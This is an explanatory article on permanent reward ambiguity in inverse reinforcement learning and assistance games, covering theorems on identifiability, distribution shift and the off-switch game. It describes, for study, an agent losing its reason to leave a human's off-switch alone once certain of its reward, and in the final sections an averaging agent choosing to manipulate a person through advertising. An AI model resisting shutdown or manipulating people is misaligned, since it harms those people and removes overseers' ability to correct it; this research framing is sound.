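# Permanent reward ambiguity as a source of caution in AI agents

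## Reward uncertainty, caution and the question of whether it lasts

Reward learning is a family of methods by which a machine infers what people want from their behavior instead of being given a goal in advance. The inference is usually incomplete because two different accounts of a person's wants can predict exactly the same behavior, so observing more of it won't distinguish them. Researchers call this permanent ambiguity "unidentifiability" or "partial identifiability". It matters for safety because an agent that is unsure what people want has some reason to be careful. Most of the agent's uncertainty goes away as it learns, and it is less clear whether the permanent part can keep it careful.

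### Learning a reward from behavior

Much of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of planning. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function, which many writers call a "utility function" in much the same sense, gives each situation or step a number representing how much people want it. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Planning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with someone's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, relies on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and choices between two answers.

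A learner need not commit to a single reward function. It can begin with a prior, meaning a probability for each candidate before any data arrive, and revise it by Bayes' rule into a posterior, its probabilities after seeing the data. For two candidates R₁ and R₂ the rule says:

P(R₁ | data) / P(R₂ | data) = P(R₁) / P(R₂) × P(data | R₁) / P(data | R₂)

The data affect the odds only through the last ratio. If both candidates predict the data equally well, that ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value.

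In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a person and a robot building one of two Tetris shapes out of blocks, where only the person knows which shape is wanted. Both shapes start from a single block on the ground, so watching the person lay it teaches the robot nothing. A later block can be informative without being decisive. Suppose that placing it to the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants, but one of two good moves for the other shape. If the robot initially gave the right shape a probability of 0.3, seeing the side placement raises that to at most about 0.46, however rational it assumes the person is, so it still bets on the wrong shape.

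The first block is uninformative, but the ambiguity is not permanent, because later moves can separate the shapes. Ambiguity is permanent when the last ratio stays at 1 for every observation of the given kind, however many the agent collects. The reward functions that fit equally well even with unlimited data make up the feasible set. Some differences between them are trivial. For example, in a common model of human choice, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predicted behavior, so no observation can reveal the constant. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who has worked on these models since the mid-2010s, gave this example to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on risks from AI. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a more serious ambiguity, which arises when the observer does not know how rational the person is. Watching the person in more environments cannot remove it.

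The words "of the given kind" matter because an ambiguity can be permanent for one kind of data and temporary for another. In the block-building game, a robot that treats the person's moves as deliberate hints can distinguish goals that look identical to a robot that assumes the person is simply doing the task.

### Why uncertainty makes an agent careful, and why the care fades

These questions are usually studied in the assistance game, a model in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows at first. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, set out the basic version, in which both players know the prior over possible rewards. Because they share the same reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without anyone having to program either motive.

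Hadfield-Menell illustrates this with a morning routine. If a robot infers a reward from watching someone wash and drink coffee, then naively optimizes that reward as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot instead makes the coffee while the person washes. Researchers still use the framework. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback for training AI assistants. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly.

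Not knowing its reward can give an AI a reason to be cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a thought experiment. Someone writes down a utility function, seals it in an envelope, and tells an AI to maximize it without looking inside. The AI guesses that the goal is paperclips and makes a few. When the person objects, the AI stops, because the objection is evidence about what the function is. An AI with paperclips as its fixed goal would have no such reason to stop, since stopping means fewer paperclips.

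Uncertainty about the reward is also a reason to keep options open. A cleaning robot that may learn tomorrow that a vase mattered shouldn't smash it today to save a few seconds. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models this idea as an assistance game between an AI and its designer. By one definition in the paper, a side effect is bad when it lowers the value the agent can still attain under the unknown true reward. The agent should pursue the reward it has while preserving its ability to pursue others.

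Both kinds of care depend on what the agent might still learn. In the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen points out that if a Bayesian agent expects no future observation to change its probabilities, then however unsure it is about its utility function, it acts as though it had one known utility function, the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) state the same result in *The Off-Switch Game* for Markov decision processes, where an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves as if its reward were known to be the average of the possibilities.

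michaelcohen's suggestion is to stop looking at how uncertain the agent is and look instead at its expected information gain. The formal version takes the agent's posterior some number of steps from now, measures how badly today's posterior approximates it (by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that mismatch), and averages over what the agent currently expects to see. An agent can have a great deal of uncertainty and an expected gain of zero.

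The gain also shrinks as evidence comes in, because the posterior concentrates on the rewards that keep predicting well and each new observation moves it less. Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a learner must eventually use up all the information in human behavior, after which it can learn nothing more about the reward by watching people. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not hold if people's preferences drift, but conceded that the models don't make clear what agents can keep learning.

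If preferences don't change, an agent loses its caution as it learns them. In the off-switch game, a simple model of a robot that could prevent a person from switching it off, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone falls to zero as its uncertainty does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch working only if it has some uncertainty. The general difficulty is known as the problem of fully updated deference: an agent that defers only to learn stops deferring once it has nothing left to learn.

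### A doubt that never ends

Permanent ambiguity might preserve the caution that an agent would otherwise lose as it learns. If two reward functions fit every possible demonstration equally well, the posterior can never settle on one of them, and an agent that reasons correctly stays unsure for as long as it runs. Designers don't have to add artificial doubt or stop the learning early to keep it unsure.

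Two commenters touched on this idea in an online discussion of inverse reinforcement learning. One pointed out that where the reward is unidentifiable, a Bayesian agent will not become certain of its utility function even in the limit. The other agreed but could not see why an agent that is certain of the policy would also need to be certain of the function. They concluded that they might not disagree and dropped the subject.

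The question deserved a longer answer, because it takes away much of the proposal's appeal. The training distribution is the set of situations, with their frequencies, that the agent's data came from. Within it, every reward function in the feasible set predicts the same behavior. So an agent whose job is to do there what the demonstrator did gets the same instructions from all of them. It is unsure of the reward and quite sure what to do, and its doubt gives it nothing to be careful about. (An agent with a different job from the demonstrator's, like the robot that makes the coffee instead of drinking it, does not get this guarantee for free.)

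A machine may not even need to be certain of the best policy to be useful. michaelcohen suggested that an agent should have a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops getting information, which might only mean being able to identify the best policy. Rohin Shah, a researcher who replied under the post, thought this too strong, since a household robot that cleans fairly regularly is fine even if it never works out the ideal cleaning schedule.

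The ambiguity begins to matter under distribution shift, when the situations or dynamics the agent meets in use differ from those in training. For example, a delivery robot that has learned from demonstrations on pavement and grass might find a sheet of ice on its direct route. Apart from the value of the ice itself, crossing earns 3 more units of reward than taking the detour. The robot assigns probability 0.9 to a reward function that values ice at 0, and probability 0.1 to one that values it at −20. These probabilities come only from its prior, because the two functions agree about everything on pavement and grass. Even a thousand more demonstrations there would not change them.

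The ice example resembles an earlier one that Hadfield-Menell described to Filan. Designers tune a robot's reward function in a park with dirt paths, grass and pots of gold, then send the robot to work in Hawaii, where it encounters lava. Because the park had no lava, the value the reward function gave lava didn't affect the robot's behavior there, and nothing prompted the designers to think about it.

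A robot that keeps its posterior still has the 0.1 probability when it reaches the ice, which may or may not be enough to change its route. But many learning algorithms return a single reward function, or only a policy. The data don't determine how such an algorithm treats ice, so the result depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A learner that goes by flatness and color might treat ice as pavement, and its robot would cross without hesitating. If people want robots kept off the ice, this is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a wrong goal that fit the training data.

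Nobody could have caught the error by watching the robot on pavement, because a robot that is still uncertain about ice behaves the same there as one that has settled the question. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a general form of this problem, predicting what an AI will do after its environment changes. Behavior only partly reveals the agent's model of the world, including the rewards it assigns, so an observer can predict only a set of actions the agent might take.

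A Bayesian robot can also end up without this uncertainty. If none of its candidate reward functions includes ice, it can't be uncertain about how much ice matters, so it has no such reason to be cautious about it. Filan made the general point that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth.

### Hedging and deferring

So far "careful" has covered two kinds of behavior. Hedging means choosing actions that do acceptably under many possible rewards, without seeking new information, as when the robot takes the detour and doesn't contact anyone. Deferring means asking, waiting or accepting correction because a person's response may reveal something about the reward, as when the robot stops before the ice and messages its owner.

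An agent defers because it expects to gain information by doing so, and the timing matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes handing a decision to someone else from asking a clarifying question, after which the agent stays in control. An agent that delays handing over a decision may learn whether it needs help at all, but it may also do something irreversible before help arrives.

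The same survey describes agents that ask only when the expected value of the answer to their best question outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The best question is the one whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty that bears on the decision, which may not be what they are most unsure about.

A question about ice fails that test while the robot is on pavement, but may pass at the edge of the ice, provided the owner knows the answer and the robot can receive it. In that case the ambiguity was permanent only with respect to demonstrations on pavement and grass, because a clear reply from the owner removes both the doubt and the reason to ask about ice again. If no reply can ever come, the doubt remains and the robot gains no information by deferring.

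A robot can hedge without being told which reward is correct, so in principle hedging can last as long as the ambiguity does. But the robot needs a rule for choosing when the candidate rewards disagree. A robot that maximizes average reward weights the 0 and the −20 by their probabilities and takes the route with the higher total. With the same probabilities, a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can choose the other route.

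## What behavioral data cannot reveal about a reward, and when that is harmless

### One policy, many rewards

Whether permanent ambiguity can keep an agent careful depends on what stays ambiguous. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described every reward function that would explain an optimal agent's policy. This large set always includes the function that gives zero reward to every state. Under that function, all policies are equally good, including the observed one, so demonstrations from an optimal agent can never rule it out.

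Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a policy π to be optimal. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists a reward for each state. P_a gives the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π gives those probabilities under the policy's own actions. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps following the policy. So the inequality means that the agent never gains by taking another action for one step and then returning to the policy.

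The reward functions that satisfy these inequalities fill a region, and the demonstrations don't show where in it the true one lies. Ng and Russell picked a point by a rule of thumb, preferring reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. The rule may be sensible, but it comes from the designers, and the data neither support nor contradict it.

Amin and Singh split the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity covers differences that have no effect on optimal behavior in any environment, such as the units of reward. Valuing four states at (1, 2, 3, 4) or at (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) leads to the same choices in every environment, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second. They also count the all-zero reward as representational ambiguity, since no series of experiments on an optimal agent can rule it out.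 An agent pursuing a single reward function is unaffected by getting the units wrong, but the units matter for an agent that averages several candidates, because doubling the numbers in one candidate doubles its weight.

Experimental ambiguity is uncertainty about the reward that remains because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y, though less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit every move the agent makes in that maze. The experimenter can tell the explanations apart by moving the walls. The agent's behavior in one new layout shows that it values y, and its behavior in another shows that it prefers y at 4 steps or fewer to x at 11 steps or more.

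An experimenter who can choose any dynamics, meaning any probabilities of moving between states, can learn nearly everything about the reward this way. The procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the list of candidates each time, until it finds the best state and the worst. Then, for each other state, it lets the agent either stay there for sure or gamble between the best state and the worst, and it adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The odds at which the agent switches give the state's value on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can test all the states in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed.

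Amin and Singh concede that nobody can rearrange the world so freely. They also tested a weaker experimenter who can only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best of 100 mazes and the best setting of the method. Choosing mazes one after another, each to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, was an effective way to recover the true values.

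### Ambiguity that a task can tolerate

Amin and Singh wanted to know the reward itself, for example to use it in a new setting. Many users of reward learning only want an agent that acts well, so some of the ambiguity doesn't matter to them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a general test.

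They treat a data source as a function f. It takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with that reward would produce, given unlimited time. A full description of how the person acts in every state would be one example, and a complete record of the person's comparisons between pairs of behaviors would be another. They treat an application as a function g, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the user wants from it, such as an optimal policy for a particular environment. If the true reward is R*, a sensible learner ends up with some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). All such R′ together are the feasible set. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

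f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

An application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source when any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. Tolerance is always relative to the data, and whether a feasible set is too big depends on what it is used for. The delivery robot's two candidate reward functions disagree only about ice and have the same f. They also have the same g if g is the best route across pavement and grass, but they may not if g is the best route across town in January.

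### What noisy demonstrations leave open

To apply the test, one has to know which reward functions a given kind of data can't distinguish. Skalse and colleagues let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. They describe each feasible set by the changes one can make to a reward function without changing the data, and they rely mainly on three such changes.

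Potential shaping moves reward around in time. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state (and 0 to states where the task ends), and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives this extra reward on entering a state and gives it back on leaving. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can travel to its goal through a halfway point with Φ = 10, while Φ is 0 everywhere else. Entering the halfway point adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the detour's total discounted reward doesn't change. Over any whole journey the extra terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, which the agent can't choose. The constant that Hadfield-Menell mentioned, which one can add to every reward unnoticed, is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state of a task that never ends.

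Redistribution over successor states moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping its average the same:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)], with s′ drawn from τ(s, a)

where τ(s, a) gives the probability of each next state. Say a shuttle drops its passenger at the north gate of a campus or at the south gate, with equal chance. A person who gets 1 from the ride either way, and a person who gets 11 at the north gate and −9 at the south gate, both average 1. They'll board the shuttle on the same occasions.

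Then there is free variation on transitions that never happen. Skalse and colleagues call it masking. If X is the set of transitions that nobody can reach from the starting states, the requirement is only that

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) for every (s, a, s′) outside X

Inside X the reward can be anything. In the delivery robot's training, every step onto ice belongs to X.

How much of this freedom remains depends on how the person behaves. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the person usually takes good actions and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

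π(a | s) = exp(βA(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ open to the person. A(s, a) is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other, by the amount that action falls short of the best. β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1, the person chooses an action 1 unit worse than the best about 0.37 times as often as the best, and an action 3 units worse about 0.05 times as often, so the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is.

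Theorem 3.3 shows that such a person's policy, given the dynamics, the discount factor and β, determines the reward function up to exactly two transformations: potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy model, in which the person gives up some reward to keep their choices varied. Theorem 3.4 covers an observer who sees only the person's movements, not the policy itself. This observer also can't learn anything about transitions that never happen, which adds a third transformation, masking of unreachable transitions.

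An imperfect demonstrator reveals more about the reward than a perfect one because its mistakes show how much better some actions are than others, not only which are best. This also resolves two ambiguities that Amin and Singh had to accept. The observer can rule out the all-zero reward, since a demonstrator with nothing to gain would act at random. The observer can also determine the scale of the reward if β is known, but not knowing β creates a more serious problem.

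*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined under the maximum causal entropy model, when rewards depend only on the state and the action. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 numbers and the policy supplies 30, so 10 remain free no matter how many demonstrations the observer sees.

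They also show what the missing numbers are. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where λ sets the amount of noise, the sum runs over the next states, and the value function is the long-run payoff that the person can expect from each state. An observer can therefore know precisely how someone acts and have no idea how well off they are in one state compared with another. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as one of separating immediate rewards from future ones, since a person may choose an action for what it brings now or for where it leads.

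### Why this makes no difference in training

Suppose the learner will act in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The value of an action is its average immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Redistribution doesn't change these averages, so it doesn't change the value of any action. Potential shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order stays the same. Rewards on unreachable transitions don't enter the calculation. Every reward function in the feasible set therefore has the same best actions, and the ambiguity is harmless in this application.

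This proves the main objection to relying on permanent ambiguity, at least for familiar situations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves the stronger result that, for the two noisy models, all the reward functions in the feasible set rank every policy in the same order. The result therefore also covers a learner that can't find the optimal policy and has to choose between mediocre ones. Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity "unproblematic". If the demonstrator is perfect, the reward functions in the feasible set have the same optimal policies but may rank the others differently, which can be a problem for a learner that never finds an optimal policy.

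If one policy is best under every reward function in the feasible set, it is also best under any weighted average of them, and no other policy has a better worst case. So the agent will choose the same policy whether or not it hedges. It also has no reason to ask a person, because every possible answer would lead to the same action.

Some of the proof's conditions are demanding. The learner needs the right model of how the person's behavior relates to the reward, which Skalse and Abate say is unrealistic, and it needs unlimited data. The aim must be to find a good policy rather than, for example, to describe what the person values. The type of data also matters, because in some environments even a complete set of comparisons from a judge who never errs is not enough to find the best policy.

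The environment must also stay the same, including the dynamics and the discount factor. The coffee-making robot's actions have different results from the person's, so it plans with a different τ from the one in the demonstrations and gets no guarantee.

### When the dynamics change

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's patterns of behavior change when the rules around them change. Cao and colleagues cite it to explain why a reward that fits the observed behavior isn't always enough. Predicting what people will do in a changed environment requires knowing the rewards they actually respond to.

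The shuttle shows what can go wrong if its route changes to favor one gate. The flat reward (1, 1) and the uneven reward (11, −9) were indistinguishable when both gates were equally likely. Here is the average value of a ride under each.

| Chance of the north gate | Flat reward (1, 1) | Uneven reward (11, −9) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (training) | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 | −7 |

Whether the gap matters depends on the alternatives. Suppose walking is always worth 2. In training, walking is better under both rewards. When 90% of rides end at the north gate, walking is still better under the flat reward, but the shuttle is far better under the uneven one. When only 10% of rides end there, walking is again better under both, so the ambiguity is harmless even though the two estimates now differ by 8.

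Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes the table. It holds for any true reward function, any training dynamics, any new dynamics, and any choice of one number for each state and action. There is always a reward function that differs from the true one only by redistribution in training, and whose average reward in the new environment equals the chosen number for every state and action where the dynamics have changed.

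The proof only requires solving two equations. If the rewards at the two gates are x and y, fitting the training data requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, and averaging 9 on the new route requires 0.9x + 0.1y = 9. The solution is x = 11 and y = −9. There would also be a solution if the target were 500 or −500, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations can't conflict. The result extends to every data source that can be computed from the values of actions, including optimal demonstrations and both kinds of noisy ones.

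In an example by Skalse and Abate, an agent learns on a slippery grid, where heading right takes it directly right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for landing on either diagonal, while another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for landing on either diagonal. Heading right then has an expected reward of 1 under both. Once the floor is dry and the agent goes exactly where it heads, the same move gets 3 under the first reward function and −3 under the second.

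Changing the discount factor can cause the same problem when the reward includes potential shaping. With Φ = 10 at the halfway point, shaping added 9 on entry and subtracted 10 a step later, and the two canceled at γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.8 discounts the later loss to 8, so the detour now looks better by 1. With Φ = 1,000 it looks better by 100, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

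Skalse and Abate prove that the data alone can't guarantee that small changes in the environment have small effects. They use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is small exactly when optimizing one of the two loses little reward according to the other. After any change in the dynamics, however slight, the feasible set contains reward functions that are the maximum distance of 1 apart.

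If the shuttle's odds move from 50/50 to 51/49, a ride can still average 9, but only if the rewards at the gates are 401 and −399. A learner that considers only rewards between −20 and 20 will estimate the ride's average reward at between 0.62 and 1.38, which is always worse than walking. This suggests that a small change in the odds can do great damage only if the learner considers enormous rewards possible. If the odds move to 90/10, ordinary rewards are enough to do such damage.

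These theorems describe which reward functions the data fail to rule out, but they don't predict that a learner will pick a bad one. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states are very different from those in training, as with the ice, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. Theorem 4.2 shows that similar problems arise from much smaller differences, when all the states are familiar and only the transition probabilities have changed.

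A simple safety rule that makes a robot careful when it sees something new would not help at the shuttle stop, because nothing there looks new. The robot would have to notice that the route had changed and remember that its data determined only the average of the two gates.

Cao and colleagues give an example of a bias that settles such a question without anyone deciding it. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, assumes that the probability of a course of action depends only on the rewards collected along it. The data allow any v in the formula above, but this assumption is like choosing one that is the same in every state, which tacitly treats the demonstrator as myopic.

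### What the strong result depends on

Theorem 4.2 applies only when rewards depend on the successor state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, a shuttle ride has a single reward and there is nothing to redistribute. The 11 and the −9 could still be rewards for being at the gates, but then they would influence other choices. Someone who gets 11 from being at the north gate would walk there when they can, and an observer would see it.

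Skalse and colleagues point out that one can rewrite any task so that its rewards have this simpler form, by adding states that record what just happened. But an observer may have no data about the added states. Assuming the simpler form is then a substantive claim about what the person cares about, and it may be false.

Even where the claim is true, the n free numbers that Cao and colleagues counted remain ambiguous, and a change in the dynamics can expose this ambiguity. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 sets the reward for leaving the north gate 10 too low, and compensates by raising the reward of every action that might lead there. When the shuttle has a 50% chance of going to the north gate, the right compensation is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, and the errors cancel. If the chance rises to 90%, the compensation should be 8.1, but the learner still adds 4.5, so it undervalues the ride by 3.6.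 The learned reward is wrong here too, but the damage is more limited than under Theorem 4.2, because one error at the north gate has to be consistent with every action that leads there.

Skalse and Abate show that assuming something about the true reward, such as that it is simple, doesn't help by itself. Their negative results hold for every true reward function, including simple ones, since each has alternatives that the data can't distinguish from it and that order the policies very differently after the change. The assumption can help if the algorithm returns only reward functions that are simple in the same sense, since this may exclude the alternatives that matter. Then, if people's rewards are usually simple and the simple reward functions that fit the data are close to each other, the learned reward will probably be close to the true one. But this inductive bias helps only if it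 happens to match what people want, and the demonstrations can't be used to check that.

### Data from several environments

The more dependable remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. An observer who sees how people value the shuttle at 50/50 and again at 90/10 has two equations for two unknowns and can solve for the reward they get at each gate. With five possible stops, the observer would need five routes with suitably different odds.

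Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two data sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone, provided each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't. They add that, within a single environment, most kinds of data seem to leave much the same ambiguity. Adding a new kind of feedback in the same environment may therefore help less than collecting the same kind in a different one.

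For rewards that depend only on the state and the action, Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough. If the observer sees noisily optimal behavior under two different discount factors, or in two environments whose dynamics differ sufficiently, the reward function follows up to a constant. The reason is visible in their formula. Each environment gives an expression for the same reward, with its own policy and its own unknown v, and the two expressions have to be equal:

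λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ τ₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

There is one such equation for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, that makes 40 equations for 20 unknowns, whereas a single environment left 10 numbers entirely free. The environments have to differ enough, because otherwise many of the equations repeat each other. The equations never determine the constant, but it's harmless. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same approach with two or three experts who share one reward function but face different dynamics or discount factors. In one case, two experts are in the same environment and differ only in how patient they are.

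Designers who collect varied data shrink the feasible set of rewards, which gives the agent less reason for doubt and reduces the harm it could do by guessing wrong. How much they can shrink the set depends on the environments they have access to. Amin and Singh note that an experimenter with a fixed list of environments can do no better than try them all, and any ambiguity left after that is permanent.

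## Ambiguity that matters even in familiar situations

By construction, every reward function in the feasible set predicts the same behavior in training. Permanent ambiguity is therefore irrelevant there for an agent that only copies the person.

To act well, an agent also needs a correct model of how the person's behavior depends on the reward, and nobody has one for real people. Without one, the feasible set also includes reward functions under which opposite actions are best, even in the training environment.

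### Separating wants from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner that has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The learner already knows the environment and the policy exactly, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching.

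Suppose that one compatible pair is a perfectly rational planner p with the reward function R. Now define the anti-rational planner −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who wants R and always maximizes it behaves exactly like a person who wants −R and always minimizes it. The same behavior also fits a person who wants nothing, where the reward is zero everywhere and the planner returns the policy π regardless of the reward.

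The general result is a "no free lunch" theorem, the usual name for proofs that inference can't succeed without assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can always return the same policy, whatever reward function it is given. So even a complete record of someone's behavior doesn't, by itself, rule out any reward function.

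An agent in this position also can't do much to limit its regret, the amount by which its policy falls short of the best possible total reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. A choice between two buttons shows where the half comes from. If rewards run from −1 to 1, an agent that presses one button may get −1 when the other would have given 1, a regret of 2. Tossing a coin between the buttons lowers the worst expected regret to 1, and no other policy does better, but an agent that chooses at random is no use to anybody.

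### Why simple explanations and more data do not help

Scientists also face theories that no data can tell apart, and they usually prefer the simpler one. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will ever change the odds between the two, but this hardly matters to a physicist, who could use either to make the same predictions. Ambiguity about preferences matters more because an AI that maximizes one set of preferences may act very differently from an AI that maximizes another, even if both sets predict the same human behavior.

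A preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying p to R produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several useless pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One is the person who wants nothing. Another implies that nobody has ever made a mistake. It combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action gives the most reward right now, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

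The explanation that people would accept is probably longer. It has to include the size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the explanation would have to cover why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to define what counts as rational, but cultures disagree about this, and one person's answer may change within hours. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

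The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so a simplicity prior gives both pairs about the same probability. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the useless pairs.

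Observing the person in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Amin and Singh's experimenter could learn nearly everything about an agent's reward by changing its environment, but only because the experimenter knew that the agent was optimal. If the planner is unknown, (p, R) and (−p, −R) both correctly predict what the person does in each new environment.

### Improving on the person

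A reward function R and its negative, −R, can both explain ordinary behavior, without the implausible assumption that people are perfectly anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may have gone by the odds because she wants the money. Or it may be that she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and took his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and Alice's call is sensible under both.

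A program that copies Alice will call whichever explanation is right, but an assistant meant to improve on her play must give advice that depends on what she wants. Suppose the assistant can see Bob's cards. If Bob has the tens, it should tell her to fold if she wants the money and to call if she wants Bob to win. If he doesn't have them, the advice is reversed. There has been no distribution shift, since the table and the cards are the ones she always plays with. More generally, the best policy under R is the worst policy under −R in every environment, including the one where the data came from.

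Most people would say they could tell what Alice wants by watching her play other hands, especially hands where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but argue that this judgment already relies on many assumptions about how people think. They use the term "normative assumptions" for these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody can get from observation alone. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. Inspecting the procedure in Alice's head could also help, but only for someone who knows what its parts stand for.

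An appendix to the paper gives a reason why permanent doubt can make an agent less careful when an unlikely possibility would be very valuable if true. Suppose an agent can change what a person does, through manipulative advertising or something worse. Afterwards, the person's behavior fits two accounts: either the agent has overridden what the person wants, or the person truly wants the new thing. The agent gives the second account a probability of 1%. Leaving the person alone is worth 10. Steering the person toward something very easy to satisfy is worth 9.5 on the first account and 100 on the second, which averages 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4. An agent that averages over both accounts will therefore manipulate the person, whereas an agent that was sure of the first would not.

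### Comparisons by a judge who never errs

Ambiguity can affect familiar tasks even when the learner knows that people make no mistakes. If a judge compares pairs of behaviors without error, even unlimited comparisons give only an ordering of the behaviors. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments the comparisons reveal only the order of the reward values and which of them are zero.

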